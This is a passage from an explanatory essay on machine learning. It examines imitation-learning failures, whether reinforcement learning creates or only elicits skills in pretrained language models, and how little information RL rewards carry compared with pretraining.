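This leaves out a small constant factor. With a million possible policies and 1,000 demonstrations, the result is about 1.4%, whether the attempt takes 50 steps or 500. Since a departure can ruin at most the whole attempt, the expected loss grows with T instead of T². The learner needs more demonstrations if the expert's behavior varies. The guarantee also assumes that the learner faces the same kind of task as the expert did, which may not be true in a new domain.

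In 2021, Pedro Ortega and colleagues described a different failure, in which a model wrongly treats its own actions as evidence. For example, a disease might have two equally common forms, A and B, which need different drugs. Doctors know the form from a blood test, so they always give the right drug and continue it after a bad day, but the test is missing from the records. The right drug brings improvement on 70% of days and the wrong one on 10%.

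A model trained on these records has to guess the first drug. Suppose it gives drug A and the patient doesn't improve. In the records, patients given drug A always had form A, so the model keeps giving drug A every day. It should switch to drug B, because its own guess wasn't evidence about the patient, and the bad day reduces the probability of form A from 50% to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%.

Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem because their demonstrator did its experiments in view of the learner and had no information the learner lacked. Scientific papers often share these features, but many records of expert decisions, like the doctors' records, leave out information the experts used.

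Reward would help with both failures, because RL trains a system on the results of its own actions. Expert advice during training can also help. In DAgger, a method that Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon introduced in 2011, the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for each situation it gets into. Ortega and colleagues propose a similar remedy for mistaken evidence. An expert with access to the blood tests would recommend drug B for three quarters of the patients who had a bad day on a randomly chosen drug A, and the model would learn to switch. Both methods need an expert, so they are of little use where nobody knows the right action.

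### Which new domains can prediction reach?

A model can learn what the texts in a documented domain contain without reward. The experiment with the 265 books is fairly direct evidence, although 56% on a multiple-choice test is far from mastery. In a smaller experiment with lecture transcripts from technical courses, Yang raised exam accuracy from 48.26% to 53.87%. Practical skills may be harder to learn this way than facts. Texts with many worked examples should help, because they contain demonstrations as well as facts.

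In a checkable domain, imitation can combine what different demonstrators know, but it requires demonstrators. Without them, planning is more promising. The rules of a newly invented board game are a complete world model, so a system could search through possible games without reward-based training, much as Deep Blue did in chess.

In Yang's thesis, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out a similar search in AI research. It proposed changes to the code for training a small language model, software ran the experiments, and Claude saw the scores before proposing more changes. After ten rounds, its best version reached the target performance in 19.7 minutes, down from 35.9, although the best human version took less than 2.1. Like the coding agents that learned Brainfuck, Claude had earlier been trained with RL on other tasks, but its weights did not change during the search. When the researchers instead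 used RL to train a model on such scores, its ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not. These results suggest that learning a domain where answers can be checked requires some way of using the results of those checks, but not necessarily RL in that domain.

A planner needs a goal, but in an uncharted domain the goal may be something nobody can show it in an image, such as the unknown cause of a disease. It could still aim to learn, by choosing experiments for which its theories predict different results, because the outcome will count against at least one of them. But it would need theories worth comparing, and in the experiments described here, researchers either supplied the variables in advance or used a model that already had knowledge of the field. Nobody has yet shown that a system can master an uncharted domain, either by prediction alone or by RL.

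## Does RL give a pretrained model new skills or bring out old ones?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model made by applying RL to a base model without SFT. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was in the requested format, so the RL training didn't specify how the model should reason. During training, its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and to try another approach when one failed. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

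Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and discovered strategies by playing against itself, DeepSeek's R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a vast amount of human mathematics. Other researchers soon reported that base models sometimes reflect on their own reasoning before any RL. DeepSeek's RL may have taught the model to reason, or it may have made the model use reasoning skills it already had more often.

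Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, say that training elicits a capability if it makes behavior already within the model's reach more frequent, and creates one if it changes what the model can practically produce. Almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero, so whether a behavior is within reach depends on how many attempts the model gets. Li and Liu add that knowing the training method isn't enough to tell whether it elicited or created a capability. A model can gain a capability by imitating a stronger system's solutions, and RL can raise a test score a great deal through elicitation alone.

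### Counting attempts

Researchers usually measure what is within a model's reach with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is about 92%. A model that usually fails on its first attempt may therefore almost always solve the problem within a few hundred attempts.

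Nobody knows p in advance, and drawing exactly k attempts gives only a noisy yes or no for each problem. The standard method is to draw a larger number of attempts, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k would include a correct one:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If a model makes ten attempts and one is correct, 126 of the 252 possible groups of five leave out the correct one, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

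A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so a model that scores higher than another with one attempt per problem can score lower with many. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises its success rate on one to 90% but lowers the other to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 2%. With 256 attempts, the trained model averages 50% and the base model 99%.

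### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four base models, three Qwen2.5 and one Llama, with versions that other teams had trained with RLVR. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the six benchmarks ranged from grade-school to competition problems. The RL models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for coding problems and for math problems with images, although the starting models in those comparisons were already instruction-tuned.

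Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on competition problems that it had not trained on:

| RL training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The early loss at 256 attempts is tiny. After 150 training steps, three of the six RL algorithms tested were slightly above the base model on these problems, and all six were slightly above it on an easier benchmark. The decline became clear only with further training. The more robust finding is that RL added little at 256 attempts but more than doubled the success rate with one attempt.

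The RL models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. Of 30 AIME problems, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts, and the RL model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the RL model solved 20, 19 of which the starting model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find correct answers more efficiently but does not teach it new kinds of reasoning. They argue that this happens because nearly all the model's attempts during training resemble what the base model would write. Attempts that differ are mostly nonsense and get no reward, so training pushes the model back toward familiar reasoning.

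By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning trained to imitate its answers, scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that a teacher can supply reasoning patterns the student would not have found. However, R1 was itself trained with RL, so some of that reasoning may have come from reward. The comparison doesn't show how much of it R1's own base model could already produce.

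### Are the extra successes lucky guesses?

A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 guesses. If many of the successes a base model reaches only after many attempts came from bad reasoning or luck, pass@k would exaggerate what the model can do.

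Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate under 5%. The base model solved 25 such grade-school problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer had correct reasoning. For the AIME, they first removed questions that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Of the six remaining hard questions that they could judge, the base model had valid reasoning for five and the RL model for four. The coding results followed the same pattern, and it is nearly impossible for a program to pass every test by luck.

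These checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole effect, but they cover few problems. To exclude lucky guesses, Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning correct. They reported that, by this measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead of its base model on recent AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts, though this result depends on the judge's reliability. The base model's catch-up at very large k is therefore weaker evidence in contests with short numerical answers than in coding.

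### Amplifying what pretraining left

Other experiments support the view that RL mostly amplifies what a model learned in pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of math datasets, where each dataset had its own style of solution, and then applied RL. The models converged on one style from the mixture. Which style they converged on depended on the mixture and could also depend on the model's size.

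In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Fang Wu and colleagues analyzed the limit mentioned earlier, that RL cannot reward an answer too rare to appear in its samples. This limit applies only to direct reinforcement. All of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so rewarding success on an easy problem can also raise the probability of solving a hard problem that the model has never solved. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens and how far it extends.

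Some evidence for amplification comes from rewards that contain no information. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen math model with random rewards, and its score on a standard set of problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to a rule in the algorithm that limits how much one update can change a probability. On average, this rule favors answers that the model already tended to give, and for Qwen those were often right.

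Clay and colleagues found that the effect also depends on the training prompts. When they gave a Qwen model random rewards on 100 math prompts, its math scores rose. With 10,000 varied chat prompts, one math score barely improved and another fell. OLMo 3, which lacks Qwen's strong bias toward correct mathematics, got worse with both sets of prompts. Training on the math prompts lowered its accuracy on grade-school math problems from 86% to about 32% but left its general knowledge and instruction following mostly intact. With the chat prompts, all three abilities collapsed.

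A higher score after RL therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Researchers who report a higher score need to compare it with the score after training with random rewards, and to test more than one family of models.

Clay and colleagues also varied how often a model produced the target behavior before RL. The task was to write a particular movie quotation, with a reward of 1 for the whole quotation and 0 otherwise. A model that began with a success rate of 3.5% reached 99.9%, while a smaller one that began at 0.5% reached only 10%. Models that never produced the quotation learned nothing. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for similar sentences, the smaller model rose from 0.5% to nearly 50%.

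A competition math problem gave a similar result. The model solved it about 4% of the time before RL and 10% after RL with an all-or-nothing reward. When a judge gave partial credit for five important steps, the success rate rose to 92%, and some of the solutions differed from the reference solution. The obstacle here was the all-or-nothing reward, not RL in general. But the judge could reward those steps only because someone had already solved the problem, and in a new domain people may not know which steps deserve credit.

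### Training for longer, or from an earlier point

Critics of Yue's conclusion note that it concerns the RL of early 2025, which was fairly short. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer, running more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They regularly updated the reference model in the KL penalty so that the policy could keep changing. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The largest gains came on puzzles where the starting model was weak, while coverage still narrowed on some math benchmarks. The starting model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers, which makes it hard to separate what RL discovered from what distillation had already made possible.

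Tianzhe Chu and colleagues tested whether what a model learns carries over to changed conditions. In their card game, the player combines four cards with arithmetic to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL raised the model's success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task that changed how directions were worded, RL raised the score from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. The model needed some SFT before RL, because its output was otherwise too disorderly for RL to work. These results favor RL over SFT for learning rules that transfer, but they don't show whether the base model could have found the same solutions in many attempts.

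In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied RL to each copy. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised pass@1 on grade-school math from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though it never used a worked solution.

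The effect of RL on pass@32 also depended on whether SFT came first. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, as in Yue's experiments. When Bansal and colleagues applied RL directly to the pretrained model, both rose. They suggest that the earlier SFT causes the narrowing because the model had already been trained on solutions to the same questions, so RL refines those instead of finding others.

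That explanation does not fit all of Yue's results, because the math models in that study also received RL without a separate SFT stage, and their coverage still narrowed. Qwen's developers may have included enough worked solutions in pretraining to have a similar effect, but neither study tested this. The studies also covered different numbers of attempts. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, and some of Yue's base models overtook their RL-trained versions only beyond that point.

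The early successes were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve at all, and the reported scores exclude those runs. On competition problems, direct RL did worse than SFT. Making the model four times as large raised its scores but not the gain from RL. Pretraining the original model on 10 billion more tokens of mathematics and reasoning did increase that gain. SFT on an average of 23 solutions per problem, instead of one, beat RL when the models were allowed 8 or 32 attempts. Where people can provide many different solutions, imitation seems to give a model more variety than its own exploration does.

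### Combining old skills

Much of the best evidence for new skills concerns composition, which means putting known operations together. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of invented functions that transform strings of characters. The model could then apply each function alone, but it had not practiced applying one to the result of another. RL with a reward for correct final answers taught it to do so. The skill extended to longer combinations than those in training, and to a different task for which the model knew only the separate operations. Next-token prediction on the same kind of data did not have these effects.

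Other studies, using larger problems, also found that practice at combining skills carries over. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined math problems in pairs, so that a model needed the answer to one to solve the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69% accuracy after RL on these pairs, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used the number game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and used arrangements of operations absent from the training problems. They learned balanced arrangements, which split the work into two similar halves, before long chains in which each step depends on the last.

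RL on separate skills has been less successful. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of math skills, one skill at a time, and often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they could not solve problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that RL on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined task.

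*Select and Improve* (2026) challenges Yuan's result more directly. It used chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. If the SFT examples included some chains of two, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without such examples, RL produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part. Yuan's model learned to combine functions without examples. One possible reason is that it had been pretrained on a large body of text containing many multi-step procedures, so it may already have learned in general to feed one result into the next. Nobody can check this without knowing what the pretraining data contained.

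### Shortcuts that nobody taught

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a domain and generating all of the pretraining data. The domain is a game of rewriting strings. Each of 20 letters has one to three short strings it can expand into, and no two letters share a string. For example, "a" can become "qs," "q" can become "nd," and "s" can become "iq." Contraction reverses this. To reduce "ndiq" to one letter, a player contracts "nd" to "q," which gives "qiq," then "iq" to "s," which gives "qs," and then "qs" to "a."

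They pretrained a small transformer on random sequences of single expansions and contractions. In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to the letter it came from, using at most 256 tokens. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended with the right letter, and 0 otherwise. No program checked whether the steps in between followed the rules. A solution made of single contractions fits within the limit at level 1 but not at levels 2 to 5, where the model has to find a shorter way. Training used only levels 1 to 3.

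Before RL, the pretrained model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved ten problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After RL, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

The model did this by using steps that were absent from its pretraining data. One kind compresses a sequence, such as rewriting "nds" directly as "a." Another makes two independent contractions at once, such as rewriting "ndiq" as "qs." For the first few thousand rounds of training, the model mostly became better at single contractions. Compressed steps began to spread after about 5,000 rounds and outnumbered single contractions by about round 12,500. Simultaneous contractions spread later. By the end, most of the compressed steps were ones the model had found earlier and was reusing, much as a mathematician turns a long derivation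 into a lemma.

This is stronger evidence that RL created a new skill than a rise in pass@1 would be. RL never rewarded an answer at level 4 or 5, so it could not simply have made rare solutions to those problems more common. The model already knew the rules, but RL taught it shortcuts for applying them on easier problems, which it then used on harder ones. However, a problem that a model fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and there were only 32 problems at the two hardest levels. With a higher token limit, the base model might also have solved some of them one contraction at a time.

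Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model. They used SFT to teach it to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, and hid the gates' familiar names so that it could not rely on what it had learned in pretraining. Before RL, it solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within a 128-token limit but rarely solved a larger one, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, with only 16 attempts each. A program checked every step and found that no success relied on an invalid step.

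The model also used a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required, on seven of the nine circuits where it applied. Like the shortcuts the model had practiced, this one removes a part of the circuit whose output never changes. The model never found a structurally different simplification, (X and Y) or X = X, which would have helped on 11 circuits. So the new skill went beyond the training examples, but only to closely related cases.

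### Why RL did better than copying its own successes

The string experiment also compared RL with rejection fine-tuning (RFT), in which the model imitates its own successful attempts. RFT improved faster at first, then leveled off, while RL kept improving. The RFT model explored at least as much as the RL model and tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules of the game.

An invalid shortcut can get into a successful attempt by luck. RFT then copies it along with everything else in that attempt. RL uses the failures too. Suppose a model makes G attempts at one problem, n succeed, and a certain action appears in k+ of the successes and k− of the failures. Leaving aside some details of the algorithm, RL pushes the action up or down in proportion to:

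k+/n − k−/(G − n)

This is the share of successes that contain the action minus the share of failures that contain it. For example, if 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures, the result is 2/4 − 9/12, or −0.25, so RL makes the shortcut less likely. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 from each attempt's reward also gives the shortcut a negative total, 2 × 0.75 − 9 × 0.25, or −0.75. RFT discards the failures, including the nine that contain the shortcut, and trains on the four successes, half of which contain it.

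This difference is easy to overstate, because a model trained to match the four successes would also use the shortcut less, about half the time compared with 69% (11 of the 16 attempts). RFT and RL push the model in the same direction when fresh attempts are unlimited, so Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the gap to small samples. Their groups contained only four attempts, and RFT trained repeatedly on the accepted ones, including any mistakes they contained.

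If that is right, a developer could narrow the gap by checking each step of a successful attempt before training the model to imitate it. This is easy in the string game, but where only the final result can be checked, failed attempts may be the best available evidence about which steps do not help.

### Three starting points

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that no general answer exists to the question of whether RL creates capabilities, because the answer depends on the model's state beforehand. Two measurements describe that state. One is how often the model produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts. The other is how reliably it performs each part of the solution when someone tells it which part to do and gives it the intermediate result. They define three regimes:

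- **Amplification:** The model can do the parts and sometimes produces a full solution. RL should make success more frequent, with most of the gain at small k.
- **Composition-limited:** The model can do the parts but rarely or never puts them together. RL can create something new here if the model succeeds often enough to earn a reward.
- **Acquisition-limited:** The model lacks some of the parts, so it probably needs more prediction training or SFT first.

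Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any ten. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. The problems required two to four operations, including both F and G, and RL rewarded only attempts in which every step was correct. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results on 150 new problems were:

| Training before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@1 after RL | pass@64 before RL | pass@64 after RL |
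|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |

The most important result is in the second row. The model performed F and G perfectly on their own but learned nothing about combining them from RL, because it never produced a complete solution and so never received a reward. A hundred examples were enough for it to produce some solutions that RL could reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern.

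Gemma-3-1B had also mastered both operations and failed every test problem in 64 attempts, but RL raised its pass@1 to 48%. Qu found in the training logs that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL, and those rare successes were apparently enough. Whether RL can start depends on the training problems, and a model may solve some of those even if it fails every test problem.

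Another result shows that the second measurement, which tests the parts separately, can miss a skill that a model has only in context. Some models learned G only from 300 combined examples. They almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, but they could use it inside a longer solution, and RL raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that adding measurements of the parts improves predictions based on how often the model produces full solutions.

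### Mid-training as preparation for RL

If RL needs a model to succeed occasionally, developers can use earlier training stages to make that happen, which Qu describes as a purpose of mid-training. On this view, developers should judge a mid-trained model by how much it later gains from RL, which its current scores may not reflect. Qu cites Feiyang Kang and colleagues, who found that models with higher scores after SFT sometimes ended up worse than lower-scoring ones after identical RL, and that pass@k at large k better predicted performance after RL.

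Differences between model families also suggest that the gains from RL depend on earlier training. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that a Qwen and a Llama base model, each with 3 billion parameters, responded very differently to RL, and they tried to explain the difference through mid-training. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues identified four habits that help a model improve through RL: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backward from the goal. After further pretraining on text rich in these habits, a model that had stopped improving was able to benefit from RL.

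*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* used artificial reasoning problems, whose parts the researchers controlled, to separate the effects of the three stages. RL helped most on problems that were hard but still within the model's reach. Moving some of a fixed compute budget to mid-training could also improve how well the later RL generalized. So even where RL creates a skill, the model may be able to learn it largely because of earlier training on prediction.

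### What the regimes explain

Qu's account reconciles several results that seemed to conflict. Yue's base models already solved most of the test problems in 256 attempts, so one would expect RL to amplify existing skills. Bansal's early checkpoints had much more room to improve, and RL raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After SFT had raised pass@32, further RL increased only pass@1. The failures in OMEGA and *Select and Improve* fit the composition-limited regime, in which knowing the parts is not enough. The movie quotation that models never learned because they never generated it also fits this regime.

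The string experiment also fits, but only if we count the easier problems. A researcher who measured only levels 4 and 5 would have found no full solutions in 1,024 attempts and might have predicted that RL would fail. RL succeeded because the model sometimes solved problems at levels 1 to 3, and what it learned from them transferred to the harder levels. We can't predict from the regimes how far such transfer will go.

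The regimes also do not explain why coverage shrinks. Amplification implies that RL will add little at large k, but in Yue's longest run pass@256 fell by about five points. Sampling more randomly recovered only part of such losses, so reduced variety is not the whole reason. The regimes do not cover the spurious-reward results, which depend on the prompts and the details of the algorithm, or Chu and colleagues' finding that RL handles a changed rule better than SFT. Rare early successes are a plausible explanation for the disagreement between Yuan and *Select and Improve*, but no one has measured both models in the same way.

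This explanation may also fit any result, because when RL works on a model that seemed to have no full solutions, as with Gemma, one can always look for rare successes that the first measurement missed. Qu proposes to guard against this by classifying each model and task before RL begins, but has not yet found a principled way to set the thresholds. The experiments also used small models and artificial tasks, and even Yue's largest model had only 32 billion parameters. A more demanding test would make such predictions for a large model in a field where people do not already know how a solution divides into parts.

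## Why does RL learn so slowly without pretraining?

At a machine learning conference in 2016, LeCun said that if intelligence were a cake, unsupervised learning would be the bulk of it, supervised learning the icing, and RL the cherry (Synced, *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, 2019). "Unsupervised" was then the usual word for what he now calls self-supervised. In his January 2017 slides, *A Path to AI*, LeCun estimated that RL supplies a few bits of information for some samples, supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting video millions of bits per sample, though he called the bits from video unreliable.

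The slides also quote an argument by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10^14 connections, and a person lives for about 10^9 seconds. Setting all those connections from experience would take about 100,000 constraints per second, and Hinton thought only the senses could supply that many.

If LeCun and Hinton are right, RL depends on self-supervised learning much more than the reverse.

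### How much information a reward carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, seeing an event that had probability p gives log2(1/p) bits, so rare events are more informative. If an attempt succeeds with probability p and the reward is simply pass or fail, the average information per attempt is at most:

H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

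If a model succeeds at a task with probability p = 0.5, a pass/fail reward gives 1 bit of information per attempt. At p = 0.001, a success gives about 10 bits, but successes come about once in a thousand attempts and each failure gives almost nothing, so the average is about 0.011 bits. The average is the same at p = 0.999, so turning a model that usually succeeds into one that almost never fails is also slow.

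Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compares this limit with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model can learn at most about 16 bits from one token of text, because that is how many bits it takes to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. This maximum falls to about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and Ord estimates it at about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In the earlier example, a model that gave "jumps" a probability of 0.20 would gain 2.3 bits from seeing it.

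Now take a long agent task. OpenAI's o3 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that an attempt used about a million output tokens. The most a model could learn from a million tokens is:

| Training method | Information from 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Prediction, at the start of pretraining | 16 million bits |
| Prediction, for most of pretraining | 3 million bits |
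| RL, if half of attempts succeed | 1 bit |
| RL, if one attempt in 1,000 succeeds | 0.011 bits |

For a math problem with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the comparison is 30,000 bits to 1.

These are upper limits, and Ord warns that a model may learn much less. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 had about 10^12 parameters and 10^13 tokens of training text. That works out to about 3 bits of storage per token, which would be enough to hold most of the information in the text.

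RL attempts also take a lot of chip time to produce. In pretraining, a model processes all the tokens of an existing text at once, but it has to write an RL attempt one token at a time. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and only 5% to 20% in RL.

### Finding the first success

A model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Suppose a question has one correct answer, 20 tokens long, and an untrained model picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its chance of producing the answer is (1/50,000)^20, or about 1 in 10^94. A trillion attempts per second since the Big Bang would total only about 4 × 10^29. Even if a billion billion different wordings were acceptable, the chance would be only about 1 in 10^76.

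Suppose pretraining raises the probability of each correct token, given the ones before it, to 0.8. The chance of getting all 20 tokens right is then 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, so roughly one attempt in 87 earns a reward. The random typist is 312 bits away from the answer and the pretrained model is 6.4 bits away, so pretraining has supplied about 306 bits.

Even 1.2% is a slow start. The group-based algorithms described earlier learn nothing when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. *Knapsack RL* (2025) gives the chance that a group of N attempts will contain both a success and a failure:

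1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

With 16 attempts per group, nearly every group is useful at a success rate of 50%, about 17% are useful at 1.2%, and 1.6% are useful at 0.1%. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves more generally that the policy gradient shrinks toward zero as rewards become sparser.

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because Go avoids this problem. Every game has a winner, and a player facing a copy of itself wins about half the time, so even two random players get close to 1 bit of information per game. The search also gave AlphaGo Zero a target for every move. A model learning to answer chemistry questions has no equally weak opponent to beat. Han and colleagues' proposal to begin with a tiny vocabulary would help, but even with eight symbols, a random 20-symbol program has about a 1 in 10^18 chance of matching a particular one,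 so training would have to start with much shorter tasks.

RL does not need pretraining in principle, and in practice RL can learn without it where success is common from the start. To learn to write long answers in ordinary language, RL needs either pretraining or some other source of early successes.

### How much performance RL compute buys

In another analysis from October 2025, Ord estimated how much performance developers gain from extra RL compute. RL can improve a model's reasoning at a given length, and it can also let the model reason for much longer, which costs more money every time the model runs. Ord attributes most of the improvement in the first reasoning models to longer reasoning, which was about 30 times as long in one comparison.

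Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts of accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest, which OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%, a slope about half as steep. Ord concludes that developers need 10,000 times as much RL to match the effect of 100 times as much reasoning, though the exact accuracy figures imply a little over 4,000 times. A later chart covering both o1 and o3 shows a similar slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

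Ord then estimated how much RL compute it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which had required about 100 times as much pretraining compute. He used earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much reasoning compute gives about the same improvement. Doubling the number of powers of ten again, from three to six, gives a million times as much RL compute. This figure is much less certain than the first because it combines two rough conversions, and one of the earlier estimates comes from experiments with a board game.

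At first, RL could still improve models with little extra compute because developers had been doing so little of it. If RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL would raise total training compute by only about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected RL's low-compute gains to end soon after that point.

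Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but disputes how much follows from this. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and Ord had to read slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also make the slope steeper. Although long reasoning is expensive at first, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. For example, reaching about 27% on a set of hard math problems took one OpenAI model 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and a newer one 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell by only about a factor of three.

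### A few bits about the right thing

RL more than quadrupled R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME, even though it seems from the information argument that RL should barely work. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that R1-Zero's RL training consisted of 5.3 million attempts and therefore supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. DeepSeek had pretrained the underlying model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which at Ord's 3 bits per token is more than eight million times as much information.

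RL probably works despite receiving so little information because some bits are more useful than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that most of the bits in pretraining concern things that don't matter for a particular task, such as which of two synonyms an author chose. A pass-or-fail reward carries far less information, but all of it is about whether the model succeeded, so the signal can be much clearer. The essay adds that RL often produces large gains within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes within ten.

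The essay cites as evidence that SFT on a model's own successful attempts usually works less well than RL, even though SFT has a target for every token. The string-rewriting experiment in the previous section suggests that SFT on successes also does worse because it discards the information in failed attempts. The two explanations could both be true, but the comparison can't show that the value of the bits fully explains the gap.

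Ord accepts that some bits of information are worth more than others, and that the internet contains a lot of text worth very little, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. He guesses that RL's shortage of information limits the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. Pretraining improved models in thousands of areas that their developers never targeted, because it drew on everything people write about. He expects fewer such unexpected improvements from RL.

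Thinking Machines Lab used LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights, to test how many trainable parameters RL needs. The smallest correction, rank 1, has about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On math problems, RL that trained only this correction did as well as RL that changed every weight. But in SFT on large datasets, small corrections ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

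Thinking Machines Lab had predicted this from the information limit. One of its RL runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, far fewer than 3 million parameters can store. The result fits the idea that RL makes small, precise changes to a model that has already learned a lot. But because the correction could store far more bits than the rewards contained, we can't tell from the experiment how many of those bits the model learned.

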